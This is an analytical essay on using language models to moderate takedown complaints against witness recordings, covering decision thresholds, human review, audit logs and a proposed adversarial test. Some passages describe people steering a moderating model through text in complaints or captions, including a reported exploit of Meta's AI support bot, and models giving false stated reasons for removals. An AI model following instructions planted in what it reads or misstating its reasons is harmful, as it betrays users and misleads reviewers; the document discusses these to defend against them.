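A language model could help most in a copyright dispute by reading both works. Comparing the two articles would have been enough to reject the notice that accused Press Gazette of copying The Verge "word for word". A person with three seconds per request can't make that comparison, but a model can make it for every notice. For a recording, software can line up the frames and sound of the two files, and the model can identify what they share and whether the shared part is the claimant's.

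A model is good at finding dates in a messy web page, a caption or a complaint, but an ordinary program should compare them, because the comparison needs no judgment and a program makes fewer mistakes. Without access to upload records or archive captures, a model can only judge whether a date looks plausible, so it may miss a backdated article that was designed to look plausible.

Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered around 80 languages. Wider coverage could matter a great deal for war footage, because whether a clip documents a killing or celebrates it often depends on its caption. Human moderation is uneven across languages even in rich countries. In June 2025 YouTube had 246 moderators who had recently reviewed at least ten videos in German, but six in Slovak, three in Irish and none in Maltese. A system can cover a language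 without handling it well, so platforms should publish error rates for each language.

Language models should also be better at recognising repeated complaints. Even if every notice is worded differently, a model can detect that forty senders in thirteen countries all claim to have written the same article. Such a cluster is a reason for a person to look at the senders, but a poor reason to reject their notices automatically.

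### What can go wrong

A complaint that cites the right statute, gives a reference number and keeps a calm tone looks more credible than an angry one with spelling mistakes. Good writing used to be weak evidence of a serious claimant, but now anyone can get it from a chatbot. A platform can reduce the influence of writing style by giving the model only the factual claims in a complaint, such as the work, its date and the sender's connection to it. The model then misses any useful explanation that doesn't fit those categories, so a human reviewer should still see the full text.

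A language model can also repeat the same error on every copy of a video. Suppose people have posted 1,000 copies of the arrest video, and each moderator has a 5% chance of wrongly removing a copy. If a different person judges each copy, about 50 will disappear. If a single model with the same error rate judges them all identically, the average loss is still 50, but there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 will disappear. The two systems are equally good for pirated films, but human moderators are much safer for evidence, because one surviving copy may be enough to preserve it.

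Consistency helps against mass reporting, because if a model always gives the same answer about a recording, repeated reports don't improve a campaign's chance of getting it removed. However, a model may answer differently when the wording of the complaint changes. Organisers could then rephrase their reports until one succeeds, unless the platform applies its first decision to later reports of the same recording.

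Language models can give plausible but false reasons for their decisions. A model might write that a caption glorifies violence when it only names the dead, and a reviewer who can't read the language may accept this. The stated reason may also have had nothing to do with the decision. A platform can check by changing the fact the model cited and running the case again. If the platform substitutes a plainly neutral caption and the model still removes the video, the removal did not depend on the caption.

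Some people will try to steer the model through the text it reads. The complaint, the caption and any words in the video all come from people with an interest in the result. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to other people's accounts, in an exploit that affected about 20,000 Instagram accounts. A moderator does a different job but has the same weakness, so a model that reads messages from strangers shouldn't also have the power to carry out what they ask.

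### How sure a platform should be before it removes

How sure a platform needs to be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a complaint is valid, *R* the harm of wrongly removing the recording, and *L* the harm of wrongly leaving it up. Removal does harm only if the complaint is invalid, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *R*. Leaving the recording up does harm only if the complaint is valid, so its expected harm is *p* × *L*. Removal is the better choice when

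(1 − *p*) × *R* < *p* × *L*

and rearranging this gives

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*).

If wrongly removing a recording is four times as harmful as wrongly leaving it up, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The ratios in this table are only judgments, but they show how much the threshold should vary:

| Recording and complaint | *R* compared with *L* | Remove if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of a feature film, copyright notice | Equal | 50% |
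| Film of a killing, reported as graphic violence | 4 times | 80% |
| Arrest video, claim over a song in the background | 9 times | 90% |
| Intimate image, request from the person shown | One-ninth | 10% |

Platforms should publish the ratios they use. If a platform counted only its own legal costs, it would set *R* close to zero, and following the formula would then mean removing nearly everything.

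The 80% threshold applies to the least certain removal, so a platform can't show that it meets the threshold by reporting average precision. Meta's 91% on Facebook, for example, could be the average if 70 of every 100 removals were 99% certain and the other 30 were only 72% certain. Those 30 removals should not have happened under the threshold.

The probability also has to be accurate. If a model gives 1,000 complaints a probability of 80%, about 800 of them should be valid. A model's own statement that it is "80% sure" may not meet this test, so the platform has to compare past scores with careful later reviews and adjust the scoring to match. It should do this separately for police and war footage, because scores that are accurate for graphic videos in general could be far too high for the small share that witnesses film.

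Putting a warning screen on a film by mistake does less harm than removing it by mistake. If wrongly screening a witness's film does only a quarter as much harm as wrongly leaving up propaganda, the formula gives a threshold of 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. The threshold should be a little higher in practice because some viewers will click through, so the screen prevents only part of the harm when a complaint is valid. If a quarter of that harm remains and *L* is 1, the expected harm of screening is 0.25 whether or not the complaint is valid. The expected harm of leaving the film alone is *p*, so screening is better once *p* exceeds 25%. The expected harm of removal is 4 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 0.25 only when *p* exceeds about 94%. A platform that can use warning screens should therefore be much more reluctant to remove the film than one that can only remove it or leave it up.

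For intimate images, by contrast, *R* is small, because each extra hour online can do lasting harm to the person shown and the uploader can usually post a blurred version. A threshold of 10% would not help an officer who wants the arrest video removed, because the driver is clothed and the chance that the request is valid is close to zero. It might help someone who pretends to be the prisoner in a photograph of abuse, so the platform still has to confirm who sent the request. The Take It Down Act's deadline applies to any valid request, whatever the ratio.

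### Limiting what the model can do

**Separating detection from removal.** One model can examine the recording and the complaint and report what it finds, while a different program or a person decides what to do. The examining model can't remove anything, so someone who fools it still has to get its misleading report past the program or person that decides. The main objection is the cost of having people decide. If a person reviewed each of the 98 million or so uploads that TikTok removed automatically in the EU in the first half of 2026 for one minute, the work would take about 1,800 people. TikTok's EU moderation staff has shrunk by more than that since October 2024, by 2,616 people. Most of those uploads probably don't need human review, so TikTok could spend far less by limiting the extra review to recordings of public events. TikTok says it already removes uploads automatically only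 when it is highly confident, and names nudity and youth safety as the most clear-cut cases.

In 2022, the EU's highest court gave a legal reason for caution about automatic blocking in *Poland v Parliament and Council*. Poland had challenged the copyright rule that in practice makes large sharing sites filter uploads. The court agreed that the rule limits freedom of expression, but upheld it because it includes safeguards for users. It held that a filter that can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with that freedom, and that the law can't require platforms to block material if they would have to assess its legality independently. The bystander's song seems to be such a case, because the match shows only that the song is there. Anyone who argues that language models can now make this assessment would first have to show that the models do it well. The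 ruling concerns copyright filters that the law requires, so it doesn't directly cover a platform that removes a war video under its own rules.

When a recording shows officials or armed conflict, the platform could delay removing it for up to 24 hours, meanwhile putting a warning screen over it and not recommending it until a person has reviewed it. This protects recordings when they matter most. But it also lets propaganda stay up for as much as another day, and propagandists may learn to put uniforms in their videos to qualify for the delay. Recordings of attacks in progress and intimate images should be exempt. India's three-hour deadline for complying with government removal orders would also rule out a full day's delay there.

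Human review matters more before closing a channel than before removing one video, because closing a channel removes everything on it. Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns after reporting 12 million channel terminations* reports that most of the roughly 12 million channels YouTube closed in 2025 involved spam, scams or other deception. Reviewing each for five minutes would take a million hours, or about 550 people working for a year. YouTube had over 8,600 full-time moderators in mid-2025, so this would be expensive but possible. YouTube could cut the cost by reviewing only channels with at least a year of ordinary uploads, although spammers would then buy old channels. Hiding each channel during review would deal with that.

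Human review now often comes after an automated takedown. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* describes creators who got their channels back hours or days later, when human reviewers reversed the automated closures. YouTube says a person reviews every appeal, and TikTok says it sends appeals to moderators. Meta gives appeals against account closures as an example of decisions that people will keep making, but does not promise this for appeals over a single removed post.

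The Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide internal complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely" by automated means. Supervision could mean that a person watches the video, or that one manager checks a sample of a model's decisions. Sampling would save money, but if the model misclassified a video, the uploader would have little chance of having a person review it. The person who decides a complaint should watch the recording and read the caption before seeing the model's reasons, because a fluent explanation is hard to disregard.

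TikTok says that in 2024 over 96% of what it removed automatically came down before anyone had viewed it. Unless the uploader kept the file, the platform may have the only copy. A stored copy makes appeals, outside review and later audits possible. It also puts the people shown at risk, because hackers could steal it and police could demand it. The platform should encrypt stored recordings, record who opens them and delete most of them once the appeal period ends. It should delete intimate images sooner unless somebody disputes the removal.

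An uploader who is told who complained and why can answer the accusation far better than one who receives only a general notice. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes how TikTok penalised a video by the British fact-checking charity and rejected its appeal without a meaningful explanation. Full Fact couldn't tell whether a person had looked at the video. TikTok called the penalty a moderation error and reinstated the video after the charity published its account.

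Naming the complainant is harder to justify. TikTok promises never to tell users who reported them, and a woman who reports her former partner needs that confidentiality. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell uploaders whether a notice led to a removal and whether automation was involved, but to name the sender only where strictly necessary. A reasonable compromise would be to name governments and copyright claimants and describe other complainants by type. On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta has already made its notices to users more specific when it removes a post after a formal government report.

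**Keeping logs for outside auditors.** For each decision, the platform could record:

- the hash of the recording, the complaint and the account that sent it
- the version of the model and the instructions it received
- the facts the model relied on, its score and the threshold
- what the platform did, whether a person took part, and the result of any appeal

With logs of an automated moderator's decisions, an auditor could rerun a decision and find every other recording affected by the same error. Platforms may object that logs reveal private information and help spammers avoid detection. These are reasons to restrict access to the logs, which platforms could do by letting auditors view them on the platform's premises. Published statistics are a poor substitute for the logs, given the problems that Trujillo and colleagues found in the platforms' data.

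EU law already requires the largest services to pay for a yearly independent audit. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 21 platforms and two search engines. The European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had not given researchers adequate access to public data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. It also preliminarily found that Meta's procedures for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions fell short. The Oversight Board's confidential access to Meta's new system is useful, but other people can't check what it saw.

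### A test with true and false complaints

A platform could test a moderator's resistance to misuse before giving it any power. The test would use, say, 300 authentic recordings of police, officials, soldiers and companies, in at least ten languages. Testers would need the original files and the consent of whoever holds them. The recordings should be unpublished, because a language model's training data may include famous cases and the right answers to them.

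Each recording would get two complaints on the same ground, one false and one valid. To make the valid one, the testers change the circumstances:

| Ground | Pretextual complaint | Valid complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | A stranger cites a backdated copy of the bystander's video | The bystander objects to another account's full repost |
| Graphic violence | Someone reports a relative's post that names the victim | Someone reports the same clip, posted with a boast |
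| Likeness | An officer says the genuine video is a deepfake | An officer reports an altered version in which he hits the driver |
| Intimate image | Someone claims that the clothed driver is exposed | The driver reports a version that shows an exposed body |

A pretextual complaint can still be legally valid, so the testers should use only pretextual complaints that are also invalid. Three experts who know the law and the language should label each case without seeing the model's answer. The testers would leave out cases on which the experts disagree and report how many they left out.

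Testers would write each complaint in a plain version and a polished one, with the same facts in both. The moderator would judge each version several times, in a copy of the system that can't affect the live site. It should also judge each recording without a complaint. If it still removes an authentic video, the fault is in how it reads the video, and no check on complaints will fix it. A separate set of complaints should contain text that tries to direct the model, and only the testers and the platform's security staff should see those.

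The testers should report at least these measures:

- the share of pretextual complaints that led to removal, by ground and language
- the share of valid complaints that led to removal in time
- how often the plain and polished versions led to different decisions, and in which direction
- how often the moderator changed its answer when nothing had changed
- how often a stated reason survived the check of changing the fact it cited
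- the share of cases sent to people, and how long each recording was offline meanwhile

The last measure prevents a model from passing the test simply by sending every case to a person and leaving the recording offline until someone reviews it. Human moderators should judge the same cases, since a model that is wrong 3% of the time may still be an improvement on them.

The 300 recordings are enough to rule out a high failure rate. If the moderator accepted none of the 300 pretextual complaints, its true failure rate on complaints like these would probably be below 1%, because a moderator with a 1% rate would get through all 300 without a failure only about 5% of the time. Even a few cases can show whether writing style affects decisions. If polished wording changed six decisions from "keep" to "remove" and none the other way, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 3%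 of the time.

Passing such a test would show that this version of the moderator, with these instructions and thresholds, resisted the kinds of false complaint the testers had thought of. It would not show how many authentic recordings a platform wrongly removes, because that also depends on how many false complaints arrive. A 1% failure rate would be excellent on a test, but across the roughly 190,000 false ownership claims YouTube caught in 2025, it would mean about 1,900 wrongful removals. The platform should repeat the test, with some new recordings each time, whenever it changes the model, its instructions or the rules it applies. The testers should publish the method and the scores but withhold the false complaints that succeeded, because anyone selling takedowns could copy them.
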